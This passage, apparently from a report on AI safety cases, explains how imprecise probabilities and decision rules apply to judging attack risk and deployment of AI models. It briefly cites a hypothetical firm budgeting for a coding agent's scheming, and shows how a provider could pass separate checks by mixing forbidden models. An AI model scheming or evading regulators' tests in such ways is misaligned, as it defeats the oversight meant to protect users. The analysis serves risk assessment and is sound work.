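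With more claims, the lower bound is the result of the sum-of-doubts rule, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, and the upper bound is the smallest belief. For Barrett and colleagues' seven components, each believed at 99.3%, this gives

1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

as the lower bound and 0.993 as the upper, so the range is [95.1%, 99.3%]. With the made-up beliefs of 60% to 90% that Barrett and colleagues tried first, the range is [0, 60%].

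Similar bounds apply to the chance that at least one of several things happens, which is at least the largest of their probabilities and at most their sum. RobotCorp, the hypothetical firm with the coding agent, allowed a risk of 1 in 20,000 from malice and 1 in 40,000 each from mistakes and scheming. If each risk were exactly at its limit, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, however the three were related. Knowing how they were related could change this total by at most a factor of two, so the firm would do better to check the three figures.

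### Sparse data

Ranges can also come from a shortage of data. A Beta(a,b) distribution behaves like a record of a successes and b failures in imagined earlier attempts. In the imprecise beta model, assessors fix the total number of imagined attempts, s, but leave open how many of them succeeded. Each possible split gives one prior distribution, and the model uses all of them. After k successes in n real attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds lies between

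k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

Counting every imagined attempt as a failure gives the lower figure, and counting every one as a success gives the upper figure. With s = 2, a common choice, zero successes in 200 attempts give [0, 2/202], or about 0–1%. With no data, the formula gives [0, 2/2], the vacuous interval.

The width of the range therefore reflects the amount of evidence. After 20 failures the upper probability is 9.1%, and after 2,000 it is 0.1%. The lower probability stays at zero until an attempt succeeds. If the 201st attempt succeeded after 200 failures, the range would become 1/203 to 3/203, or about 0.5–1.5%.

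The data do not determine s. With s = 1, the upper probability after the 200 failures is 0.5%, and with s = 10 it is 4.8%. A larger s suits assessors who want more tests before being persuaded. The model also assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, so its range applies to another volunteer like these and does not include uncertainty about real attackers.

### Doubt about the argument itself

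In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper that discusses safety arguments about particle colliders, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when an argument leads to a tiny risk estimate, the chance that the argument is flawed may matter far more than the estimate. Their formula, like the one that Bloomfield and Rushby borrow from nuclear engineering, averages the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is not, weighted by the probability of each case.

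The earlier calculation of this kind assumed that real attackers would succeed 5% of the time if the volunteers were unrepresentative. A team that cannot defend any rate for that case can use the vacuous interval instead. Suppose the chance that the volunteers are unrepresentative is fixed at 5%. The lower probability of success is then zero, and the upper probability is

0.95 × 0.0099 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.059,

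which gives a range of 0–5.9%.

Further tests on similar volunteers could never bring the upper figure below 5%. A developer who wants a lower figure has to learn more about attackers, perhaps by paying skilled organisers to coach the volunteers for several months.

The same calculation can account for failure modes that nobody has listed. After dealing with every defeater they can think of, assessors can still reserve a few per cent for the possibility that the argument fails for some unknown reason, and use the vacuous interval for that case. If they reserve nothing, they are in effect claiming that their list of defeaters is complete.

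The calculation cannot identify the missing failure modes or determine how much probability to reserve for them. The 5% is itself a judgement, and it largely determines the upper probability. A 1% doubt gives an upper probability of 2.0%, and the two analysts' doubts of 10% and 60% give 10.9% and 60.4%. A developer could try to base the figure on how often its earlier tests were misleading, but few developers have a long record of comparing tests with real misuse.

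The vacuous interval is also very pessimistic here, since hardly anyone believes that every unskilled attacker would succeed. If a team can defend a limit of 20% in the unrepresentative case, the same 5% doubt gives an upper probability of 1.9%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers often have a partial opinion about a failure rate but not a full prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the opinion they are willing to defend, consider every prior distribution that agrees with it, and report the least favourable result that any of these priors gives after testing. Bloomfield and Rushby mention similar worst-case estimates as a way to combine subjective confidence with a record of failure-free tests.

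Suppose that before the 200 attempts, assessors are 50% sure that the success rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and have no further opinion. They want to know how sure they can be afterwards that the rate is at most 1%. The least favourable prior puts half of the belief at exactly 0.1% and the other half just above 1%. A rate just above 1% breaks the limit while making 200 failures in a row as likely as possible. Bayes' theorem then gives

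0.5 × 0.999²⁰⁰ / (0.5 × 0.999²⁰⁰ + 0.5 × 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.86.

The assessors can therefore be at least 86% sure that the rate is at most 1%, whatever the rest of their prior looks like.

A similar search for the worst prior shows that the next volunteer has at most about a 0.24% chance of success. This limit is much lower than the 1% from the imprecise beta model because it reflects the assessors' initial opinion as well as the data. If they had been only 10% sure at the start that the rate was at most 1 in 1,000, the limit would be about 0.65%.

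The result is also less pessimistic than the earlier worst-case bound, x + y − xy, which assumed that the system always fails if the claim about it is false. Two hundred failed attacks rule out an attack that always works, at least for people like the volunteers.

The method only helps if the assessors' prior belief concerns a lower success rate than the one they want to establish. If they had said only that they were 50% sure the rate was at most 1%, the least favourable prior would put half of the belief at 1% and half just above it. However many attempts failed, the results would fit both halves almost equally well, and the guaranteed belief would stay at 50%. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and have a constant success rate. Most importantly, it assumes that the tests resemble real use, so assessors have to account separately for any doubt about how well the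 volunteers represent real users.

### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another way to leave some belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with a noisy sensor watching a traffic signal. Its reading may support "red or yellow" without favouring either colour, so an assessor gives some weight, called mass, to the pair as a whole. The belief in a statement is the total mass on everything that implies it. Its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its opposite.

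Belief and plausibility work as lower and upper probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of distributions. But some sets of distributions have lower probabilities that no belief function can reproduce, as in Walley's example of two linked coin tosses.

Suppose assessors use the 200 attempts to assign a mass of 0.7 to the claim that real attempts hardly ever succeed, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The belief in the claim is then 70% and its plausibility is 100%. They then use an intelligence report about a criminal group to assign 0.6 against the claim, and leave 0.4 uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines the two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other.

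| | Report: against (0.6) | Report: uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests: for (0.7)** | Contradiction, 0.42 | For, 0.28 |
| **Tests: uncommitted (0.3)** | Against, 0.18 | Uncommitted, 0.12 |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.42 and divides the other masses by the remaining 0.58. Belief in the claim falls to 48% and its plausibility to 69%.

The rule assumes that the sources are independent, and discarding the contradiction between them can produce absurd results. A counterexample by Lotfi Zadeh can be adapted to a safety review. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that monitoring is the weakest part of a developer's defences and gives 1% to staffing, while another gives 99% to the shutdown procedure and 1% to staffing. Under the rule, staffing is certain to be the weakest part, because it is the only answer both reviewers considered possible.

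Researchers have often applied these ideas to safety cases. Six of the twelve techniques that Graydon and Holloway examined used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related form of reasoning about evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby take the variety of replacements for Dempster's rule as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They also object that such techniques merge checks that Assurance 2.0 keeps separate. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors would have to resolve the conflict between the tests and the intelligence report before calculating anything. This is sensible if there is time to investigate. Otherwise, a decision-maker can at least see from the 48–69% range that the evidence is mixed, though the range depends on masses that somebody had to choose.

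### Where the endpoints come from

Each of these methods needs an exact input that the evidence does not determine, such as s = 2, a 5% doubt or a mass of 0.7. If one exact probability is too precise for the evidence, a critic can fairly ask why two exact endpoints are any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as a regress, since doubt about the right set of probabilities seems to require a set of sets. Weighting the members of the set does not help, because averaging by the weights produces a single probability again. The encyclopedia's practical answer is that a model should be only as complicated as the problem requires. For a developer, this could mean reporting how far the endpoints move when the chosen inputs change, as the upper probability did when the doubt rose from 1% to 60%.

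A probability range can be wide because there is little evidence or because the evidence conflicts. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range will be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. A regulator who sees 0.55–12.2% cannot tell whether the analysts had too little evidence or had plenty but interpreted it differently, so the developer has to explain why the range is wide.

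Ranges are also hard to score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that no single-number score can reward honesty about imprecise probabilities as strictly as the Brier score does for point probabilities. Checking only whether the true rate fell inside the range would favour vague forecasters, because a range of [0, 1] is never wrong.

### Evidence that leaves a range unchanged or widens it

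Evidence can also fail to narrow a vacuous range. Suppose a developer starts with the interval [0, 1] for the claim that its model gives attackers no useful help. It then gets a test result that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A member of the credal set that started at 50% moves to 99%, but one that started at one in a million only reaches about one in 10,000. However strong the evidence is, some members start low enough to stay near zero, so the range is still [0, 1].

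Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that priors close to vacuous can still give useful results. For example, a developer who starts from [1%, 99%] ends up with about [50.3%, 99.99%] after the same test result. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that the vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. The imprecise beta model also gives [0, 1] for the first attempt, but it avoids the problem because each of its priors counts for only s imagined attempts, which real data soon outweigh.

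In other cases, new evidence widens a probability range, an effect philosophers call dilation. In Roger White's example, an observer knows nothing about whether a claim, X, is true. Someone who does know paints over the faces of a fair coin so that the observer cannot tell which side is heads. They then write the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and toss the coin. Before the toss, the observer gives heads a probability of exactly 50%.

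The coin lands with "X" showing. This side is heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so the observer's probability of heads must now equal their probability for X, which is anywhere from 0 to 1. If the coin had landed with "not X" showing, the probability of heads would have equalled the probability that X is false, which is also anywhere from 0 to 1.

White objects that seeing "X" seems to tell the observer nothing about whether a fair coin landed heads. He adds that the observer knows in advance that either result will widen their probability for heads to [0, 1]. If a rational person knows what they will believe tomorrow after learning more, it seems they should believe it today, yet the right probability before the toss is obviously 50%.

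James Joyce's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, treats the credal set as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. A member who is 90% sure of X has good reason to find the result informative, and moves from 50% to 90% on heads if "X" lands upwards, or to 10% if "not X" does. The two results are equally likely and these credences average 50%, so no member has made a mistake. The committee's opinions on heads spread out because its members already disagreed about X. The interval for heads is the same after either result, but the committee's state is different because each member moves in opposite directions.

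The reply works because it uses the full credal set, which is another reason not to reduce a set to intervals. I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative expected value for someone with precise probabilities. Dilation still undermines that result for someone with a credal set, so an assessor could in principle have a reason to refuse a free safety test. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore two possible remedies: changing the rule for updating the set and excluding the sets that can dilate.

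A safety test can also widen a probability range without weakening the safety claim. Suppose a team is exactly 90% sure that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and runs a test that only a model with the ability can pass, though nobody knows how often such a model would pass. If the model fails, the team's degree of belief becomes a range from 90%, if the test never detects the ability, to 100%, if it always does. The range is wider than before, but no value in it is below the original 90%.

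### Recent work on AI

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) use credal sets in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* to study how regulators should write their rules. In their model, the regulator can observe a system's test results but not its internal workings. Providers pay an entry fee and choose a licence whose value depends on those results. The regulator wants every provider that breaks the rules to expect a loss and every provider that follows them to expect a profit. Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists if and only if the forbidden distributions of test results form a closed, convex set.

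Convexity matters because a provider can mix systems. Suppose a rule requires that a model help with fewer than 1% of attempts at each of two kinds of cyberattack. Model A helps with 1.5% of attempts at the first kind and none at the second, and model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. A provider that sends half of its users to each model averages 0.75% on both kinds and passes, although every user gets a forbidden model. A checklist of separate requirements typically has this weakness. The regulator can prevent this by forbidding all mixtures of forbidden results, but will then reject some providers that comply.

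In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider that mixed three forbidden distributions equally won a licence from a regulator who tested against each one separately, but not from a regulator who tested against the whole credal set. In another experiment, with bird-image classifiers, the entry fee was 15 and a licence could be worth at most 250. A classifier trained to avoid relying on the background reached the maximum, while one that tended to rely on it could not earn back its fee. The experiments used synthetic data, image classifiers and simulated providers, but no deployed AI system. The credal set in this work describes forbidden behaviour, whereas in a safety case it would describe how sure someone is that a particular system is safe.

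Other researchers are building imprecise probabilities into AI systems. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, measure the gap between lower and upper probabilities and use it to decide when a classifier should decline to answer. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, test agents that keep a set of hypotheses about their surroundings and choose the action with the best worst-case result. These agents did better in the worst case than agents that average over their hypotheses, but only in toy problems such as choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Neither project puts a probability interval on a safety claim about a deployed system.

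## Making decisions when the probability is a range

A developer that reports a range still has to choose one action. With a 5% doubt about whether the volunteers represented real attackers, the chance that a real attempt succeeds ran from 0 to 5.9%. In this example, that probability is p, its range is rounded to 0–6%, and the developer has three options. Deploying the model now is worth 1 − 100p, which is one unit of benefit minus an expected harm that equals the benefit when p is 1%. Delaying for more tests is worth 0.4 − 20p, because the developer would release the model later, to fewer people and with better safeguards. Withholding the model is worth 0.

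With a point probability p, the developer would pick the option with the highest expected value, which is deploying if p is below 0.75%, delaying if p is between 0.75% and 2%, and withholding if p is above 2%. The range 0–6% spans all three of these intervals, so expected value no longer gives one ranking.

The options are not tied, either, because a small bonus would break a tie but does not settle this choice. If the developer were paid 0.05 units to withhold the model, deploying would still be best at the low end of the range and withholding at the high end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this insensitivity to small improvements as what distinguishes options a person cannot compare from options they value equally.

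### Rules for choosing

Several rules extend expected value to a range of probabilities. Under maximin expected value, the developer picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Under a rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, it takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected values and picks the option with the highest average.

| Option | Best case (p = 0) | Worst case (p = 6%) | 80% weight on the best case |
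|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Delay | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.16 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer using maximin considers only the worst case and withholds the model. If it also gives weight to the best case, it still withholds the model when that weight is below about 67%, delays release when the weight is between about 67% and 87.5%, and deploys when it is higher.

Two other rules eliminate options but can leave more than one. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the credal set. All three options are E-admissible. Levi, who proposed this rule, used further considerations to choose among the remaining options, such as how bad each one's worst outcome is. An option is maximal if no single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution. Every E-admissible option is maximal, but a maximal option may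 not be E-admissible.

Suppose delay were worth only 0.1 − 20p. It would beat withholding when p is below 0.5% and beat deploying when p is above about 1.1%, so neither alternative is better throughout the range and delay is still maximal. But delay is never the best of the three options at any value of p, so it is not E-admissible. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* shows that maximality and E-admissibility select the same options if the credal set is closed and the decision-maker can also mix the options. Here the developer might deploy to one user in five, which would be worth 0.2 − 20p if benefits and harms shrink in proportion. This is better than delay at every value of p, but it would be easy to overlook if the safety case listed only the original three options.

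Maximin can select an option that is not optimal under any distribution in the credal set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, describes six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximin selects the bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, but at every probability in the range, some other bet has an expected value of at least 2.4.

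Comparing only the ranges of expected values is also a mistake. Deploying with a pointless extra loss of 0.1 has a range from −5.1 to 0.9, which overlaps almost completely with the −5 to 1 of plain deployment, although it is worse at every value of p. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that interval dominance, a rule based only on such overlaps, can permit an option that is certain to be worse than another. The other rules here exclude such an option.

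### Who sets the attitude to uncertainty

The range summarizes the evidence from the 200 attempts. The weight on the best case reflects how much someone is willing to gamble, and the attempts provide no evidence about whether it should be 0%, 80% or 100%. In this example, choosing a weight is equivalent to choosing a single probability. None of the three values rises with p, so an 80% weight on the best case gives the same ranking as a point probability of 1.2%, and maximin gives the same ranking as 6%. A safety case that reported "1.2%" without explanation would present the author's attitude to uncertainty as a finding about attackers.

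Whoever writes the safety case is best placed to supply the range, the value of each option at both ends, and the points at which the best option changes (here 0.75% and 2%). The choice of weight belongs to whoever is accountable for the decision, such as a regulator, a minister or, where no law applies, the company's board. A developer collects the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the damage from an attack, so its staff have a reason to favour the best case. Fixing the weight before the results arrive also helps, because otherwise anyone who wants a particular outcome can pick the weight that produces it.

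The division is imperfect because authors can build caution into the endpoints. Suppose an author believes that the upper probability is 1.5% but reports 6% to be cautious. A regulator who puts 80% weight on the best case would approve deployment using the honest range, since a fifth of 1.5% is 0.3%, but would delay it using the inflated range. The author and the regulator have each added caution without knowing how much the other added.

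### A limit that falls inside the range

Many risk policies compare a probability with a limit. Suppose a company's rule is to release a model only if a real attempt has less than a 1% chance of success. The range 0–6% extends above and below that limit, so the rule as written does not determine whether to release the model. The table applies three readings of the rule to this range and to the range of a developer who knows nothing.

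| Reading of the limit | Range 0–6% | Range 0–100% |
|---|---|---|
| The upper probability must be below 1% | Withhold | Withhold |
| Release unless the lower probability is above 1% | Release | Release |
| A figure with 80% weight on the best case must be below 1% | Withhold (1.2%) | Withhold (20%) |

Applying the limit to the lower probability allows release until danger is proven. This rewards ignorance, since a developer that ran no tests could release anything. Applying the limit to the upper probability puts the burden of proof on the developer. Singh and colleagues say policymakers have advocated this approach for AI systems that regulators can test only from outside. They also point out that the same model might fail one round of tests and pass the next, because each verdict is based on a finite sample.

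A limit on the upper probability can be very hard to meet. The upper probability can't fall below the doubt about the volunteers, so even after 2,000 failures, this developer would need to reduce that doubt from 5% to about 0.9% to get under a 1% limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000, like RobotCorp's, would require even less doubt, and hardly anyone could defend such a low figure about human motivation.

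A law or company policy could set a separate outcome for probability ranges that straddle the threshold, such as release to a small group while the developer investigates the main source of doubt. The rule would need a deadline and a default for when the deadline passes. Otherwise, the temporary arrangement could become permanent without anybody having decided that the model was safe enough.

### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

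Some philosophers take these difficulties as a reason not to have ranges at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A range of perhaps 10–80% seems natural for the probability that the next object is toothpaste, but Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have a single figure. Two such people could have different figures on the same evidence, so on his view the two analysts at 0.55% and 12.2% need not agree, but neither should adopt the whole range as a state of belief.

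The argument uses two bets about some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person decides whether to take Bet A, then immediately decides whether to take Bet B. They know all this in advance, their opinion of H stays the same throughout, and they care only about money, valuing each dollar equally. Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5, while refusing both gains them nothing.

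1. If a rational person can have a range of probabilities, there must be an acceptable rule for how the range constrains their choices.
2. A rational person in this situation accepts at least one of the bets.
3. No acceptable rule for ranges guarantees that they will.
4. So a perfectly rational person does not have a range.

Someone with a point probability always satisfies the second premise. They find A attractive if they think H is less than 60% likely and B attractive if they think it is more than 40% likely, and every probability meets at least one condition. With a range of 10–80%, however, each bet looks good under some probabilities and bad under others. If someone with this range judges each bet separately by E-admissibility, both bets are optional, so they may refuse both.

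Elga defends the third premise by arguing against the alternatives. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. That would mean paying up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true, and Elga sees no point in rejecting an exact probability only to accept an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing A narrows the range to 60–80%, which makes B attractive. But then a person's choice would change their opinion about the rain, and by the same logic putting on a raincoat would make them more confident of rain.

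A person might instead plan to accept B after refusing A, or regard refusing both as an irrational sequence of individually rational acts. Elga answers both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. B offers her the same possible gains and losses whether or not she refused A, so he thinks rationality cannot require her to accept B in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other.

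### Replies to Elga

The third premise is false as Elga stated it. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani, 2016) explains step by step why a person who uses maximin and thinks ahead will accept both bets. The table gives the lowest expected total at the time the person decides about B, for a probability range of 10–80%.

| Decision on A | Accept B | Refuse B |
|---|---|---|
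| Accepted | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused | −$7.50 | $0 |

The person will therefore accept B if they have accepted A, and refuse it otherwise. Knowing this from the start, they are choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so they accept A. Sally's case does not refute this rule, because under maximin she considers her worst expected total, which the bet she already holds changes. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that maximin escapes his criticism.

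Chandler proves the result for any range, provided that the person knows their own probabilities, expects to choose rationally later and will remember the earlier choice. He also proves that under the same conditions a person using E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance may still refuse both bets. Thinking ahead does not help them, because these rules leave the second choice open and so they cannot predict it. Mahtani notes that the reply works only for rules that settle every choice, including Hurwicz's. She also argues that people with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable ways, so they cannot rely on predicting their own choices. The same worry applies to a company, where a new board may make the later decision.

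Planning is a better reply for organisations than for Sally. If Sally could choose at the outset among all four combinations of accepting and refusing the two bets, even E-admissibility would rule out refusing both, because accepting both leaves her $5 better off whatever the weather. Elga objects that nothing holds Sally to her plan later. But he grants that a person who dislikes breaking plans has a reason to keep them, and organisations can create such reasons with contracts, budgets and licence conditions. Suppose a developer can invest in one product that pays off only if attackers prove weak and another that pays off only if they prove strong. Two departments judging the investments separately might reject both, while a board considering them together would see a guaranteed profit.

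Others reject the second premise. Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets, because several probabilities are permissible and the person need not use the same one for each bet. Bradley and Steele also defend rules that permit refusing both. Elga admits that he has no further argument for the premise and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. His intuition is strong, since a person who refuses both bets gives up a certain $5. Still, one intuition about betting is limited support for the conclusion that nobody may suspend judgement about anything.

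James Joyce argues, in a passage that Elga quotes, that imprecise probabilities are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", so someone who picks 45% for the toothpaste claims to know more than they have learned from the bag. On this view, difficulty in choosing does not show that the range was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's reasoning, if sound, would also rule out goods that nobody can rank against each other, such as two very different careers, which seems too strong. This defence is convincing about belief, but it does not help a developer who is uncertain about attackers decide by a deadline whether to release the model.

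Philosophers are still looking for a better rule. Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), compares these cases to moral dilemmas and argues that they count in favour of imprecise probabilities. Rinard, in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes a new theory to meet Elga's challenge. Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, replies that theories of this kind have difficulty accounting for choices in a version of Ellsberg's urn problem.

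The dispute often makes little practical difference. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, points out that people with precise and imprecise probabilities generally end up behaving alike once they have plenty of evidence of the same kind. The choice of rule matters most when little relevant evidence exists and waiting for more has serious drawbacks, as in decisions about releasing a new model.

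### The cost of maximin

Elga's bets don't rule out maximin, but a single extreme distribution can determine its choice. If the developer's credal set ran only from 0 to 0.9%, the worst expected value of deploying would be 0.1, which is better than withholding. Adding one distribution with p at 6% lowers it to −5, so the developer withholds the model and gives up its whole benefit, however reasonable the other distributions are. Tripling the benefit would not change the choice, since 3 − 6 is still negative. If the set contains a distribution under which every attack succeeds, the worst expected value is −99 for deploying and −19.6 even for delay.

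Maximin can also give people a reason to avoid learning things, as Elga noted when he made his concession. In White's example, looking at a painted coin widens an observer's probability of heads from 50% to 0–100%. Suppose a bet wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before looking, the observer gives the bet an expected value of $1 and accepts it. After looking, the worst expected value is −$1, so the observer would refuse the bet and get nothing. An observer who foresees this would pay up to $1 not to look. A safety team following the same rule might turn down a free test because its result could widen the range.

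One remedy is to remove distributions that fit the data badly. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, do this for systems that classify data or learn by trial and error. Their method keeps only the distributions that explain nearby training examples almost as well as the best one does, so the credal set is smaller where there is more data. The system then applies maximin to a loss measure that focuses on the most damaging cases. In their experiments, it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions, and its average performance fell only slightly.

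The same idea works for the part of the doubt that the 200 attempts address. A success rate of zero fits the 200 failures best. If we discard every rate that would make those failures less than 5% as likely as a rate of zero would, the rates left are 0–1.5%, the same range as the confidence interval. This does not reduce the doubt about the volunteers.

Löhr and colleagues also show why developers should not build caution into the probabilities they report. In one of their examples, an outcome has a true probability of 20%, and the prediction that best limits large losses is about 39%. It is sensible to use 39% when making a cautious decision, but a developer that reports it as its degree of belief will look badly calibrated, because over many such cases the outcome would occur about half as often as predicted.

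### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems of deep uncertainty. Analysts start with a policy and search for the futures in which it fails, rather than finding the best policy for the most likely future. The method's best-known applications are in water supply and flood planning, for example along the Colorado River, not in AI.

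Analysts and decision-makers first list the available policies, the uncertain factors and the outcomes they care about. They run each policy through computer models under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. This search is called scenario discovery. They use what they find to improve the policy, then test it again. A good policy performs acceptably across most combinations, even if it is not the best in any of them.

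Regret, a common measure of performance, is the gap between a policy's value in some future and the value of the best policy for that future. If attackers never succeed, deploying has a regret of 0, delaying 0.6 and withholding 1. If they succeed 6% of the time, deploying has a regret of 5, delaying 0.8 and withholding 0. Delaying has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.8, whereas maximin led to withholding.

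Deployment fails only when attackers succeed more than 1% of the time, so an analyst would next look for a policy that might respond to that condition. Suppose the developer releases the model to a small group, watches for attacks, and then either expands access or withdraws the model. If this staged release is worth 0.8 when attackers never succeed and −0.3 when they succeed 6% of the time, its regrets are only 0.2 and 0.3. Further simulations might show that it fails when monitoring misses most attacks, or when one attacker publishes a working method before the developer can react. The developer could then improve its monitoring or keep the first group smaller. Barrett and colleagues use similar reasoning, without the simulations, to advise gradual deployment.

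Instead of probabilities, the method needs a set of candidate policies, ranges for the uncertain factors, a standard of acceptable performance, and models that connect policies to outcomes. The models are the hardest of these to obtain for AI. Water planners have long rainfall records and well-tested models of rivers and reservoirs, while nobody has a comparable model of how attackers learn to use a new AI system. The method also cannot reveal failures that none of the models can produce.

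Analysts can reintroduce probabilities without noticing when they count simulation runs. The share of runs in which a policy fails depends on how they sampled the assumptions, so failure in 30% of runs does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of failure. Running twice as many cases with skilled attackers would raise the share, even with no new evidence about attackers.

A safer method is to ask how probable the bad futures would have to be to change the decision. Let q be the probability that attackers succeed 6% of the time, and suppose that otherwise they never succeed. Immediate deployment is then worth 1 − 6q and the staged release 0.8 − 1.1q, so deploying at once is better only if q is below about 4%. Experts who disagree about the exact value of q can still settle the decision if they agree on whether it is above or below about 4%.

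## Combining confidence levels with probability ranges

Under maximin, the developer withheld its model because the probability range for a successful attack reached 6%. If the range had stopped at 1%, the developer would have delayed under the same rule and payoffs. A team that publishes only one range must therefore choose between a wide one, which is easy to defend but uninformative, and a narrow one, which may rest on a false assumption. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, avoid this choice by reporting several ranges for the same event, each with its own confidence level. They designed their model for the IPCC, whose authors often give a finding both a likelihood term and a confidence level without agreeing on how the two fit together.

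### Nested sets of distributions

The model has four steps:

1. The team sorts the candidate probability distributions into tiers, from the most plausible to those that the evidence all but rules out.
2. It forms a series of credal sets. The smallest contains only the top tier, and each larger set adds the next tier down.
3. It attaches a confidence level to each set, with higher levels for larger sets.
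4. For any event, it finds the lowest and highest probability that any distribution in a set gives, and reports that range with the set's confidence level.

For example, under a forecaster's top tier, the probability of rain tomorrow might be 40–60%. Adding the second tier widens the range to 30–70%, and adding the third widens it to 10–90%. The forecaster has learned nothing new about the weather, so confidence rises only because a wider range is harder to get wrong.

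Bradley and colleagues illustrate the model with the IPCC's 2013 findings on climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. They invent five probability curves for the amount of warming. The two in the top tier form the medium-confidence set. The probability of warming above 6°C is almost zero on one of these curves and just under 10% on the other, so they report that such warming is "very unlikely" (0–10%) with medium confidence.

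The other three curves are in the second tier, and all five together form the high-confidence set. The probabilities they give to warming between 1.5°C and 4.5°C range from a little over 60% to nearly 100%, which roughly matches "likely" (66–100%). None gives more than 5% to warming below 1°C, which is therefore "extremely unlikely". The IPCC published both findings and assigned them high confidence.

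The same curves also imply answers to questions the IPCC left open. One second-tier curve gives warming above 6°C a probability of 20%, so the high-confidence range for that event is 0–20%, compared with 0–10% at medium confidence. The 20% comes from the invented curves, not from the published findings, which other sets of curves would also fit.

The IPCC's more recent findings follow a similar pattern. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes the sixth report's conclusions that climate sensitivity is "likely" between 2.5°C and 4°C with high confidence, and "very likely" below 5°C with medium confidence. The IPCC made a sharper claim about the upper end but accepted lower confidence in it.

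Bradley and colleagues found no case in which the IPCC reported probability ranges for the same event at two confidence levels, and they recommend doing so where the evidence allows. Choosing only one level is partly a value judgement, because it suggests to readers which range to use. They would also like policymakers to say at the start of an assessment which confidence levels their decisions require.

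### The running example at two levels

The team that ran the 200 tests could report two ranges for an attempt by a real attacker:

- Success is exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% (medium confidence).
- Success is very unlikely, 0–6% (high confidence).

The first range uses only the test data and assumes that the volunteers represent real attackers. The second allows up to a 5% chance that they do not, and makes no assumption about how often real attackers would succeed in that case. Because that chance could be zero, the second range includes every distribution behind the first. Nearly all of its extra width comes from the doubt about the volunteers.

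The confidence levels here are only illustrative, and the "high" is open to challenge. One of the two analysts who disagreed about the volunteers put the probability of success at 12.2%, outside the 0–6% range. The IPCC's confidence levels depend partly on agreement, so a team that included this analyst could hardly report high confidence in 0–6%. Allowing for that analyst's 60% doubt about the volunteers would widen the range to about 0–60%. The team might have very high confidence in that range, but such a wide range would be little use to a regulator.

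The model also provides a way to combine confidence levels in a safety case, which the IPCC's guidance lacks. Suppose a case needs seven claims, each "very likely" with high confidence, and nobody knows how the claims depend on one another. Every distribution in the high-confidence set gives each claim a probability of at least 90%, and so at most a 10% chance of being false. The chance that at least one of the seven is false is then at most 70%. The team can therefore report a probability of 30–100% for the whole argument, still with high confidence.

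The confidence level stays at "high" however many claims the team adds, because ordered labels cannot show small doubts adding up. Bradley and colleagues expect some readers to find this implausible, and it is a weakness in a long safety case. If each of the seven judgements could be mistaken, the chance that at least one is mistaken should grow as more are added.

### Higher stakes, wider sets

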